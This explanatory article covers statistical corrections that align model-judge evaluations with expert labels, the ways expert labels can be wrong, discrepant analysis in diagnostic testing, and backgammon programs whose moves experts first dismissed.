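# When a model's judgments are more accurate than the expert labels used to correct them

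## What is an expert anchor, and how is a model judge corrected toward it?

A model judge is a language model that labels, grades or evaluates items in place of a person. Evaluators use judges because people are slow and expensive, and because a single test of a new system can produce far more answers than a panel could read. Because judges make mistakes, many evaluators pay experts to label a small sample of the same items, called the expert anchor, and then adjust the judge's results until they agree, on average, with the experts'. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), a paper on using model annotations in regression analysis, groups the main adjustment methods and describes their estimates as reliable "when anchored by human labels".

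Suppose a judge grades 100,000 exam answers, and experts grade a random 200 of them. The judge's share is the proportion of the 100,000 that the judge accepts, which can be counted directly. The experts' share is the proportion they would accept if they graded all 100,000, and their 200 labels give an estimate of it. The correct share is the proportion of the 100,000 answers that are right, which nobody observes directly.

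Work on correction mostly treats the share of answers that experts judge correct as the share that are actually correct. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define an answer as correct when humans judge it correct, and they state in a footnote that they take human evaluation as the ground truth. This assumption is harmless for most of what follows and makes the methods easier to explain.

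### Why the judge's own share misleads

A yes-or-no judge's sensitivity is the proportion of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the proportion of wrong answers it rejects. The two can differ greatly. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. For six of the models that wrote feedback, they compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall agreement was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, but the worst estimate of a feedback-writing model's quality was off by 17.6 percentage points.

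The direction of the bias depends on what share of the graded answers are correct. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It overestimates the share of correct answers when the true share is below 75% and underestimates it when the true share is above 75%. By the same formula, a judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity overestimates the share until it reaches about 95%, so nearly any model it grades will look better than it is.

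A model judge can agree with the experts at a high rate and still give biased scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 90% agreement can have a bias of 10 points in either direction. It could then rank two models in the wrong order unless their true scores are more than 20 points apart.

### Adding the rectifier

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for scientific data in general, corrects the average directly. Count an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. Then:

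corrected share = judge's share of the large set + rectifier

rectifier = average of (expert label − judge label) over the anchor

The judge's share rests on 100,000 grades, so it hardly varies by chance, but it may be badly biased. The rectifier estimates that bias. It rests on only 200 items and carries most of the uncertainty. (The original paper defines the rectifier with the opposite sign and subtracts it, which comes to the same thing. Its authors also point out that for a simple average this is the "difference estimator" of survey statistics.)

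Suppose the experts are right about every answer they grade, and that 80% of the 100,000 answers are correct. The judge is a lenient one, with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, so it accepts 91,800 answers, or 91.8%. The anchor might look like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 154 | 6 | 160 |
| Experts reject | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

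On these 200 answers the experts accept 80% and the judge 92%, so the rectifier is −12 points. The corrected share is 91.8 − 12 = 79.8%, which is almost exactly right, while the judge alone was nearly 12 points too high. The 36 disputes, the items on which the judge and experts differ, give the same rectifier. Of these, 6 push it up and 30 push it down, and (6 − 30)/200 is −0.12. The 164 agreed labels contribute nothing. The calculation doesn't use any information about who was right in a dispute. It moves the judge's average toward the experts' average, which was the right direction here because the example assumed the experts were always right.

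How much has the judge added? The 95% confidence interval is the corrected share plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (judge label − expert label)/n + variance of judge label/N)

with n = 200 and N = 100,000. That gives about 5.6 points either way. The 200 expert labels on their own, with no judge at all, give 5.5. So the correction has removed a real bias, but this judge is so indiscriminate that its 100,000 grades were worth nothing.

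Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by weighting the judge according to how well its labels track the experts'. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes their estimator in a form that is easy to read:

corrected share = experts' average on the anchor + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the anchor)

With λ = 1 this is the original estimator, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. In the example the best λ is about 0.46, which shrinks the interval only slightly, to 5.3 points. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would shrink it to 3.4 points even with λ = 1, and experts alone would need about 530 labels to match that. But Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of expert labels needed by more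 than half.

Evaluators use this correction on commercial systems. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) compared three versions of a production search system using 100 human labels and 8,400 judged queries. The judge's raw scores were too high for all three versions and could not separate them. The corrected scores ranked them, and a live trial on customers then confirmed the ranking with evidence other than more labels. Daily sales were about 4% higher for the winner.

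Strict judges need the opposite adjustment. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade 594,690 steps of mathematical reasoning from PRM800K, a public dataset with human labels on every step. The model accepted 83.1% of the steps and the human annotators accepted 91.3%, so the rectifier is +8.2 points.

### Correcting through sensitivity and specificity

The other common correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how many people have a disease from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges. A judge accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so that

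accepted share = correct share × sensitivity + (1 − correct share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the correct share gives

corrected share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The anchor supplies the two rates. In the table above, sensitivity is 154/160 = 0.9625 and specificity is 10/40 = 0.25, so the corrected share is 0.168/0.2125, or 79.1%. That is again close to 80%, but the estimate is much less precise than it looks. The denominator, Youden's J, is only 0.21, and dividing by it magnifies sampling error nearly fivefold. Lee and colleagues' large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 17 percentage points either way, three times as wide as with the rectifier. Fiedler recommends reporting J alongside any corrected figure and treating the figure with suspicion when J is low.

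The formula's advantage is that it can still give the right share when the anchor's mix of correct and wrong answers differs from that of the large set. Suppose the experts had graded 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, perhaps because someone built the anchor to study the judge's mistakes. The same judge would accept 96 of the correct answers and 75 of the wrong ones. The rectifier is now −35.5 points, which lowers the corrected share to 56.3%, far too low. The judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, so the formula returns 80%.

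This advantage lasts only while the judge's two rates stay the same from one set of answers to the next, and sometimes they change. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Fiedler measured a J of 0.09 for the judge Mistral Large when it graded one model's answers and 0.38 when it graded another's. Reusing a single calibration for both models in such a case can rank the weaker model higher, with a confidence interval that makes the wrong ranking look conclusive.

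### The social-science version

Political scientists and sociologists often want more than an average. They want to know, for instance, whether left-wing accounts post more hate speech than right-wing ones, which means running a regression on the labels. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, built design-based supervised learning for this purpose. It replaces each document's label with a corrected one:

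corrected label = prediction + (R/π) × (expert label − prediction)

The prediction comes from a statistical model that estimates the expert label from the judge's label and other features of the document. R is 1 if an expert labeled the document and 0 if not, and π is the probability with which the researcher sampled it for expert labeling. If experts label 100 of 10,000 documents, π is 0.01, and each difference between an expert's label and the prediction is multiplied by 100 to account for the documents that no expert labeled. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected labels. If the researcher instead uses the judge's raw label as the prediction, samples uniformly, and averages the corrected labels, the formula gives the judge's average plus the rectifier.

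The researcher must know π, which must be above zero for every document. The correction then works however biased the judge is. In one of the tests by Egami and colleagues, a model labeled texts for misinformation with 77.6% accuracy. The prevalence estimated from its raw labels was off by 9 points, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the reference value 0.6% of the time. Correcting with 100 expert labels nearly eliminated the bias and raised the coverage to 96.2%.

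### What "unbiased" promises

All of these papers prove that some estimate is unbiased, or becomes so as the samples grow. Unbiased here means only that if we drew the random anchor many times and corrected the judge each time, the estimates would average out to the experts' share. The judge's share stays the same across draws, and the rectifier averages out to the experts' share minus the judge's share, so their sum averages out to the experts' share. The estimate from any one draw can still miss by several points, and the confidence interval accounts for this error.

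That argument leads to the correct share only if we also assume that the experts' labels are true. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the same assumption. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) observes that when an evaluator estimates these rates from human labels, they measure the judge's agreement with the annotator, which is the same as its correctness only if the annotator is right. If the experts' average is wrong, correcting toward it carries their error into the result.

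Angelopoulos and colleagues write Y for the trusted label in every one of their applications, which makes it easy to overlook that these labels differ in kind. In their study of Amazon deforestation, Y comes largely from field visits, so it is close to a direct measurement. In their study of spiral galaxies, Y is a judgment from Galaxy Zoo 2, a citizen-science project in which people classify telescope images by eye. The theorem applies equally to both kinds of label.

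Researchers in this field know about the gap. Egami and colleagues list the accuracy of the expert labels among their method's limitations. Murugaboopathy and colleagues write that their methods calibrate toward the human reference "instead of objective soundness", and that their procedure cannot by itself detect a systematic skew in the annotators. Yet to make GPT-5-mini less strict, they present the annotators' acceptance rate to it as fact, writing in the prompt that "the true rate is 91.3%". Some estimators allow for expert error, such as the one in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026), but the standard ones do not.

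### How an expert label can miss the truth

The most ordinary cause of a wrong expert label is a slip, as when an expert gets tired, misreads a minus sign, or clicks the wrong box. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) distinguish this inconsistency within one person from lasting differences between annotators, some of whom are harsher than others, and from ambiguity in the items themselves.

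Experts' random slips cancel out in an average only if they reject as many correct answers as they accept wrong ones, which is unlikely when most answers are correct. If 80% of answers are correct and experts have a 5% chance of a slip on each, they wrongly reject 4 answers in every 100 and wrongly accept 1, so they mark 77% as correct instead of 80%.

An expert may also lack information that the answer depends on, such as the document being summarized. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) raises the harder problem of what the correct label should be when the text does not contain what the definition requires. Someone has to choose a rule for such cases, and a judge using a different rule will disagree with the experts even when neither has misread the text.

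Sometimes the problem is the grading instruction. If it has two reasonable readings, the expert's label reflects only one of them. Evaluators usually collect several ratings per item and merge them into a single "gold" label, which hides the ambiguity. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that many such items may have no gold label, and reports that the usual practice of choosing a judge by its agreement with these labels can lead to one that performs up to 34% worse than a judge chosen by better methods.

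Finally, the experts may share a mistaken opinion. This is the most awkward case because hiring more experts does not help. Ten specialists who learned the same wrong rule from the same textbook will agree with each other, and their systematic error will shift the average in one direction.

### Questions with an answer of their own

Experts can be wrong about a question only if it has a correct answer that does not depend on who answers it. Many questions do, such as whether a line of algebra follows from the previous one or whether a parcel of forest still has trees on it. On these questions, the accuracy gap (the judge's accuracy minus the experts', both measured against the truth) can be positive.

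For other questions, the human verdict is the correct answer. On Chatbot Arena, the benchmark Lee and colleagues use to test their correction, people see two anonymous replies and choose the better one. A model's win rate is by definition how often people prefer its replies, so a judge that disagrees with the voters has mispredicted them, however well it assesses quality. The judge might still predict the public's preference better than any single voter does, but it cannot be more accurate than the public as a whole, so here the human labels are the right target for correction. The correct answer is less clear for hate speech and sentiment, and Chew and colleagues allow for tasks where the true label differs between annotators.

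One dataset can contain both kinds of question. The annotators of PRM800K could mark a step correct, incorrect or neutral, and Murugaboopathy and colleagues counted every neutral step as unsound. A judge that accepts a neutral step is wrong under that rule, even when the mathematics is fine.

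## How can it be shown that the model was right and the experts wrong?

To show that the model was right and the experts wrong, we need evidence that is independent of both. Scoring the model against the expert labels can't provide this, because every disagreement is counted as the model's mistake. If the experts are right 90% of the time, a model that was always right would score 90%, while a model that matched every expert label, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

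The strongest evidence that the model was right and the experts wrong is a proof or an exhaustive calculation. The next strongest is a later outcome, followed by the result of a further test that favors neither side. A second decision by people who have more time or information and do not know which label came from the model ranks below these, and a change of mind by the original experts ranks last. This order is rough, and a noisy outcome can be weaker evidence than a careful review.

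### Proofs, calculations and outcomes

Anyone can check a proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model found it. For a simple game, a program can prove which moves are best by working through every line of play. The program may have a bug, but a less obvious problem is that the proof may address a slightly different question from the one the experts answered. For example, a chess move can win against perfect play and still be poor advice for someone with two minutes left on the clock.

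Calculations also depend on their inputs. MedCalc-Bench tests how well models calculate clinical quantities, such as risk scores, from patient notes. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians computed the answers to 50 of its items, and the researchers compared the original labels and their own new labels with the physicians' answers. The arithmetic is easy to check, but reading the inputs off a patient's note takes judgment. Because the researchers had flagged all 50 items for manual review, the comparison doesn't show how accurate either set of labels is overall.

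A later outcome is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the dispute. If a model classifies a scan as cancer, the experts call it clear, and a year later the tumor is obvious, the model was very likely right. But outcomes have many causes. AlphaGo won the Go game in which commentators first thought its move 37 was a mistake, but the win alone doesn't show that the move was good. Acting on a label can also change the outcome. If doctors treat a patient because the experts saw early disease, and the patient stays well, either the treatment worked or there was nothing to treat. Sometimes the outcome can be observed only if one side's judgment is followed. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans.

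### A fair umpire

Medical researchers have met this problem often, because they have to decide when a new test is better than the reference standard, the best method so far for telling who has a disease. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, give three principles for judging a new test:

1. Examine the consequences in the cases where the new test and the current one disagree.
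2. Resolve those disagreements with a "fair umpire", a test that may be imperfect but can tell disease from its absence and is not biased toward either side.
3. Look widely for an umpire. It can be the patient's prognosis, the response to treatment, exposure to a known cause of the disease, or another test result.

On this account, a later outcome can be used to decide whether the model or the experts were right. It is better evidence here than another test, because a test can miss the same things that the model and the experts miss.

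An umpire can be fairly inaccurate and still show whether the judge or the experts are right more often. Suppose they disagree on 140 yes-or-no items, and the judge is right on 95 of them. Suppose also that the umpire is fair, meaning it is equally accurate whichever side is right, and that it decides 80% of disputes correctly. On average, it will side with the judge on 76 of the 95 items where the judge is right and on 9 of the 45 where the judge is wrong. That makes 85 for the judge and 55 for the experts, a lead of 30 when the true lead is 50. In general, if a fair umpire gets a proportion u of disputes right, the expected lead is the true lead multiplied by 2u − 1. So a fair umpire that makes some mistakes but is right more than half the time will understate the lead on average, but it will pick the right winner if there are enough disputes.

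A biased umpire distorts the result more. Suppose the judge is right in 70 of the 140 disputes and the experts are right in the other 70. The umpire rules correctly 90% of the time when the judge is right, but only 60% of the time when the experts are. Overall it is right 75% of the time, not much worse than the umpire above. Yet it decides 63 + 28 = 91 disputes for the judge and 49 for the experts, which makes the judge look clearly more accurate even though both were right equally often.

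Another language model may not reliably decide whether the model or the experts are right, because language models learn from much the same text and may make the same mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares automated judges, warns that a model rater may share the judges' failure modes. The researchers used a model rater only to select items for a human annotator to decide. The rater's decisions matched the annotator's 83.5% of the time on one benchmark and 58.0% on another.

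The US Food and Drug Administration is stricter than Glasziou and colleagues. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls the further test a "resolver" and warns that a resolver which is not itself a reference standard gives "little or no useable information" about how well the new test performs. The two positions differ over whether an evaluator may assume that an imperfect umpire is about equally accurate for both sides. The umpire correctly identifies the better side only if this is true, which is hard to demonstrate without a reference standard.

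Medicine has not turned these ideas into a standard procedure. White, Langendam and colleagues (2026), in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that fitted their question. Seven were about methods, and six had established a reference standard for a particular condition, five of them by combining several tests into one. The methods fell under three themes: showing that the current standard is imperfect, comparing the candidates to replace it, and choosing a rule for accepting a new one. The reviewers found little guidance on when a new test should replace the old one, and call for formal guidance.

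### People who look again

Many disputes about text have no proof, outcome or independent test to settle them, so evaluators ask people to judge the text again, as Nahum and colleagues did in their re-annotation study of disputed labels. The second judgment deserves more weight than the original only if the reviewers have some advantage over the first annotators, such as an hour instead of a minute, or a source document the annotators never saw. The reviewers should also be blinded to the model's answer.

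*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013) reviewed 81 medical studies in which a panel of experts made the final diagnosis. The panels were blind to the result of the test under study in only 31% of them, and 83% of the studies left out at least one critical detail of how the panel worked. Such studies increasingly evaluate AI. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) reviewed 318 of them, and 97 tested a software tool.

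*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a review without blinding. Two of its authors re-examined labels in datasets for detecting hallucinations, which are statements a model has made up. They worked separately at first, but each could see the original label and the reasons two language models had given for their answers. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, they settled the label by majority vote, with the original label, each reviewer and each model counting as one vote. The two models and one reviewer could therefore overturn a label, and the new label would count in the models' favor. The FDA guidance warns against this arrangement in medical testing because a standard that incorporates the new test tends to exaggerate the test's agreement with it.

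An AI's advice can lead experts to replace a correct judgment with a wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them, and notes evidence of it in medical diagnosis. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The researchers recorded whether each estimate was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and incorrectly in 38.

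These figures are the main reason to put changes of mind at the bottom of the ranking. Anyone who counted each switch as a win for the AI would have credited it with 67 wins instead of 29. The proportion would be different with a more accurate model, but the experiment shows that trained people will abandon correct answers for incorrect ones, and that a change of mind is weak evidence of who was right.

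People can also discount advice that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave an identification task, with advice from an AI, to a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point and a sample of the general public. Both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. So an expert's keeping their own answer after seeing the model's is also weak evidence that the model was wrong.

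Hiding who wrote each label may not be enough. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave clinicians wrong advice attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The attribution made no difference to the clinicians' accuracy. Reviewers should therefore judge each item before they see either label or any explanation. The same precaution applies if the reviewer is an AI. In the paper's own experiment, imaging agents given false findings abandoned correct answers far more often when the finding was quoted from a radiologist than when it came from a software tool. The two messages also differed in format, so the radiologist's authority may not fully explain the difference.

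Even a perfectly blinded panel may share the original experts' mistaken opinions, because its members had the same training. If it does, it will side with the experts in some disputes where the model was right, so the model will have been right more often than it won. Even a model that lost most of its disputes may have been right in them.

An expert's change of mind is stronger evidence that the model was right when it comes with a reason others can check. If the expert goes back and finds a dropped minus sign, that proves the error, and it hardly matters who changed their mind. The evidence is much weaker if the expert has only been convinced by the model's explanation.

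### The chlamydia tests

In the 1990s, medical laboratories had to judge new tests for chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted infection, against a standard test that was worse. The standard was culture, in which technicians took a swab and tried to grow the bacterium in living cells. *Recommendations for the Laboratory-Based Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae* (Papp, Schachter and colleagues, 2014) describes culture as difficult to standardize and relatively insensitive, and the organisms could die in storage or on the way to the laboratory. The new tests, called nucleic acid amplification tests, copied the bacterium's genetic material until there was enough to detect. They found infections that culture missed, but because culture was the standard, each of these counted as a false positive and the new tests looked unspecific.

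The effect can be large. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, on a different bacterial disease, describes a hypothetical 1,000 infected people and 1,000 uninfected. Culture detects 60% of the infections and gives no false positives. A new test is right 95% of the time in both groups. Culture labels 600 people positive and 1,400 negative, but 400 of those 1,400 are infected. If the tests err independently, the new test is negative for 950 of the uninfected and for 20 of the infected people whom culture missed. It agrees with 970 of culture's 1,400 negatives, so its specificity appears to be 69% when it is really 95%.

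*Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) pooled studies of a molecular test for tuberculosis. The test's specificity was close to 100% when measured against standards that combined several kinds of evidence, but about 62% when measured against culture alone.

Researchers working on chlamydia knew that culture missed infections, so many ran a third test on the disputed samples, usually those that were positive on the new amplification test and negative on culture. If the third test was positive, they reclassified the patient as infected and recalculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity. This became known as discrepant analysis. The third test was sometimes another amplification test that worked in the same way but targeted a different stretch of DNA, so both tests could make the same mistake. For instance, genetic material from dead bacteria could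 turn both positive in a patient who no longer had a live infection.

Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (*The Lancet*), raised the more basic objection that the method biases both figures upward, even if the third test is perfect. McAdam (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis*, illustrated the inflation with a hypothetical example. McAdam (2001), in *Author's Reply*, called it "surprising and disappointing" to learn how often researchers used the method. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (2024) still gave it as an example of how to introduce bias.

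The new amplification tests turned out to be better anyway. Papp and colleagues excluded every study that had used discrepant analysis when they drew up recommendations for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They still judged the amplification tests better than all the other available tests and recommended them for routine use, with culture reserved for a few special situations.

### Why disputes-only review inflates accuracy

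Hadgu's objection applies just as well to models and experts. In a disputes-only review, evaluators recheck only the items on which the model and the experts disagree, and assume that every agreed label is correct. If the experts are 90% accurate and the judge 95% on 1,000 yes-or-no items, those two figures don't determine how often both are wrong on the same item. The table shows two possibilities.

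| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 890 |
| Only the judge right | 95 | 60 |
| Only the experts right | 45 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 40 |
| Disputes | 140 | 70 |

In the first column, the judge's chance of a mistake is the same whether or not the experts made one, so both are right on 855 of the 1,000 items (0.95 × 0.90). In the second column, the judge and the experts get many of the same items wrong. This is probably closer to practice, because an ambiguous question can lead both people and models trained on people's writing to the wrong answer. When both are wrong on a yes-or-no item, they have given the same answer, so the error never appears as a dispute and nobody reviews it.

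Suppose a perfect umpire settles every dispute, and the review counts every agreed item as correct. With shared errors, the 930 agreed items include 40 that both the judge and the experts got wrong. The judge was right in 60 disputes, so its reported accuracy is 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. The experts were right in 10, so theirs is 94%. Both figures are 4 points too high. With independent errors they are only half a point too high, but an evaluator who has looked only at disputes cannot tell which case applies. The 5-point accuracy gap between the judge and the experts is exactly right in both cases.

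The FDA guidance gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them, and both are wrong on 7 of those. They disagree on the other 9, and the new test is right on 8. Reviewing only the disagreements raises the new test's apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, but its real accuracy is 96.4%. This kind of review distorts the comparison of error counts even more. Among the disagreements, the old test made eight errors and the new test made one. Across all 220 patients, the counts are 15 and 8, so the old test made just under twice as many errors, not eight times as many.

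The guidance also notes that resolving disputes by coin flip will improve apparent agreement. In the shared-errors column, the judge and experts agree on 93% of items. If a coin flip settles the 70 disputes, about 35 will be decided in the judge's favor, which raises its score to 96.5% without adding any information about which labels are correct. The experts' score also rises to 96.5%, so this method shows no gap between them.

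To estimate the accuracy of either the model or the experts, evaluators also have to check some of the items on which the two agree. The FDA insists on this, and on checking them against a true reference standard. In the shared-errors case, a random sample of 100 of the 930 agreed items would contain about four errors, which implies roughly 40 among all 930. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) found several modified versions of discrepant analysis that retest a sample of agreed cases, but they think more research is needed on whether these versions remove the bias.

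Researchers can also find shared errors by inserting false statements and checking whether they go unnoticed. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of hallucinations in medical answers, assembled 834 sections of text for adjudication. In about 95% of them, annotators had disagreed with each other or with a model judge. But another 35 contained a false statement that the researchers had inserted and that neither the annotators nor the judge had noticed. A review of only the disputed sections would have missed all 35.

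Some evaluators now report what they learned from the disputes without changing the headline figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) does this for a joint infection test. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports accuracies with the disputed labels corrected, but calls this "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy".

### From disputes won to the accuracy gap

The accuracy gap comes out right in a disputes-only review for a simple reason. Each side's accuracy is the number of items it got right divided by the number of all items:

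judge's accuracy = (both right + only the judge right) / all items

experts' accuracy = (both right + only the experts right) / all items

The items that both got right cancel when we subtract:

accuracy gap = (only the judge right − only the experts right) / all items

The items that both got wrong do not appear at all. If we write the dispute rate for the proportion of items in dispute, and count each side's wins as a share of the disputes, this becomes

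accuracy gap = dispute rate × (share won by the judge − share won by the experts)

The difference in accuracy is 14% × (67.9% − 32.1%) with independent errors and 7% × (85.7% − 14.3%) with shared errors, which comes to 5 points in both cases. Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues (2001) took a similar approach to the chlamydia problem in *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia*. Earlier studies had confirmed only some of the disputed results, so Cheng and colleagues estimated how accurate the tests were relative to each other, a measure less prone to this bias.

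The FDA guidance is more cautious. It says that resolving disputes can show which test is right more often, but not how much more often. This is true of the ratio between the tests' errors, as the 220 patients showed, and the result may not carry over to a different population. But the resolved disputes alone are enough to calculate the difference in overall accuracy among those 220 patients, which is (8 − 1)/220, or 3.2 percentage points.

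A model is more accurate than the experts only if it is right in more of their disputes than they are. Suppose a review finds that the experts were wrong in 40% of their disputes with a model. On yes-or-no items, this means they were right in the other 60%. If 14% of items were in dispute, the accuracy gap is 14% × (40% − 60%), so the model is 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the experts.

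*A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* (2023) assessed a test that looks for several sexually transmitted infections at once. The new test disagreed with the reference methods in 52 cases, which the researchers settled by running a third test. The third test agreed with the new test in 34 cases and with the reference in 18. For chlamydia alone, however, the new test and the reference disagreed on 17 of 85 valid samples, and the third test agreed with the new test on 7 and with the reference on 10. Judged by the third test, the new test was therefore 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the reference for chlamydia, even though it was right in seven cases where the reference was wrong. The third test used the same DNA preparation as the new one, so a faulty preparation could have caused the same error in both.

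When items have more than two possible answers, both sides of a dispute can be wrong. The formula still works, but the two shares no longer add up to 100%. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, two automated judges, JEV and GPT-6, disagreed on 69 items from the JudgeBench benchmark. The human annotator sided with GPT-6 on 57 of them and with JEV on one. If the other 11 count for neither, GPT-6 was 56 items ahead, or 16 percentage points on the 350 items in that part of the study.

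A measured gap is also subject to chance. For a random sample of n items and a perfect umpire, the 95% confidence interval is approximately the gap plus or minus

1.96 × √((dispute rate − gap²)/n)

With 1,000 items, the 5-point gap has a margin of error of 2.3 points if the judge's and experts' errors are independent and 1.6 if they are shared. With an anchor of 200 items, the margins are 5.1 and 3.6, so if errors are independent, 200 items are too few to reliably distinguish a judge with a real 5-point advantage from its experts. An imperfect umpire makes this harder by shrinking the apparent gap, from 5 points to 3 if it decides 80% of disputes correctly.

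The formula also requires the reviewed disputes to be a representative sample of all disputes. Evaluators often start with those on which the model was most confident, since these seem most likely to contain expert errors. If the model is more often right when it is confident, it will be right in a larger share of these disputes than of disputes overall, and multiplying that share by the full dispute rate will overstate its accuracy.

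## Which moves by game programs did experts first judge to be mistakes?

Experts at backgammon and Go have dismissed programs' moves as mistakes and later accepted them. In chess, a complete calculation disproved a judgment about an endgame that experts had held for over a century. The evidence against the experts is strongest in chess, where it amounts to a proof. In backgammon it comes from simulated games, and in Go mostly from later programs' evaluations.

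### TD-Gammon's odd plays

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the early 1990s. It was a neural network that learned by playing against itself rather than by copying expert moves. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

In backgammon, two players race their checkers around a board of 24 "points" by rolling two dice. Two checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there, but the opponent can hit a lone checker and send it back to the start. Each player's last six points are the home board. Blocks there make it hard for a hit checker to re-enter the game, so players don't like to break them up.

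Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, noticed that TD-Gammon often broke up its home board for no apparent reason. In one position it had a five and a one to play. The natural way to play the one was from the six point to the five point, but TD-Gammon moved a checker from the three point to the two point. Woolsey recalled in the backgammon magazine GammOnLine (1999) that he took this habit for a quirk. He knew that neural networks often went wrong in simple positions, and he joked with Tesauro about the "TD weird play".

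To make sure, Woolsey asked Tesauro for rollouts. In a rollout, a program plays out the position after each candidate move thousands of times with different dice, choosing the moves for both sides. The better move is the one with the higher average result, or equity. An ordinary win counts as one point, and a gammon (a win before the opponent has removed any checkers) counts as two. To Woolsey's surprise, the weird plays consistently had the higher equity. He later had another program, Snowie, roll out the two moves 3,888 times each. The weird play averaged +0.410 points per game and the natural one +0.362.

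If results vary by about a point from game to game, the 95% margin of error from chance alone would be roughly 0.044 for the difference between two separate sets of 3,888 games. The difference in Snowie's results was 0.048, only just above that. But Snowie used the same dice for both moves, which removes some of the luck from the comparison, and Woolsey saw similar results in other positions.

A more serious worry is that the program may misplay the position during the rollout. Woolsey answered that the two positions were so alike that any misplay would affect both about equally. Tesauro makes a similar point about TD-Gammon's evaluations, which were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more. Errors that large would hide the difference between good moves and slightly worse ones, but they mostly canceled when the program compared similar positions.

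Woolsey also found a reason for the play that others can check. Neither player was likely to hit a checker for several turns, so the blocks in the home board were not yet useful. Breaking one early lets the player use later rolls to fill the gaps instead of piling checkers onto one point. This explanation and rollouts by two programs make a good case against the natural move.

The evidence is weaker for another of Tesauro's examples. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double four and made a move that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon recommended a different move, and its rollout put that move ahead by nearly a tenth of a point. Tesauro writes that most experts were willing to accept this result. However, TD-Gammon was used to check its own recommendation, and the two moves left checkers on quite different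 points, so its errors in evaluating them were less certain to cancel.

### The opening slot

Tesauro's best-known claim concerns opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. A player can use the one to "slot", which means putting a lone checker on the five point and hoping to cover it next turn. The five point is very valuable, but the opponent may hit the checker first. The safer alternative is to "split" the two rearmost checkers. According to Tesauro, experts had slotted almost universally for 30 years. In 1992, Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout that favored the split, and by 1995 the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

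In *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (2006), Robertie writes that the split was the accepted play with a 2-1 for at least 150 years before the 1970s. Slotting then became so dominant that by the end of that decade a player could go through a whole tournament without seeing a split. TD-Gammon's choice of the split was therefore a return to the older move, and it went against a fashion that had been dominant for perhaps 15 years.

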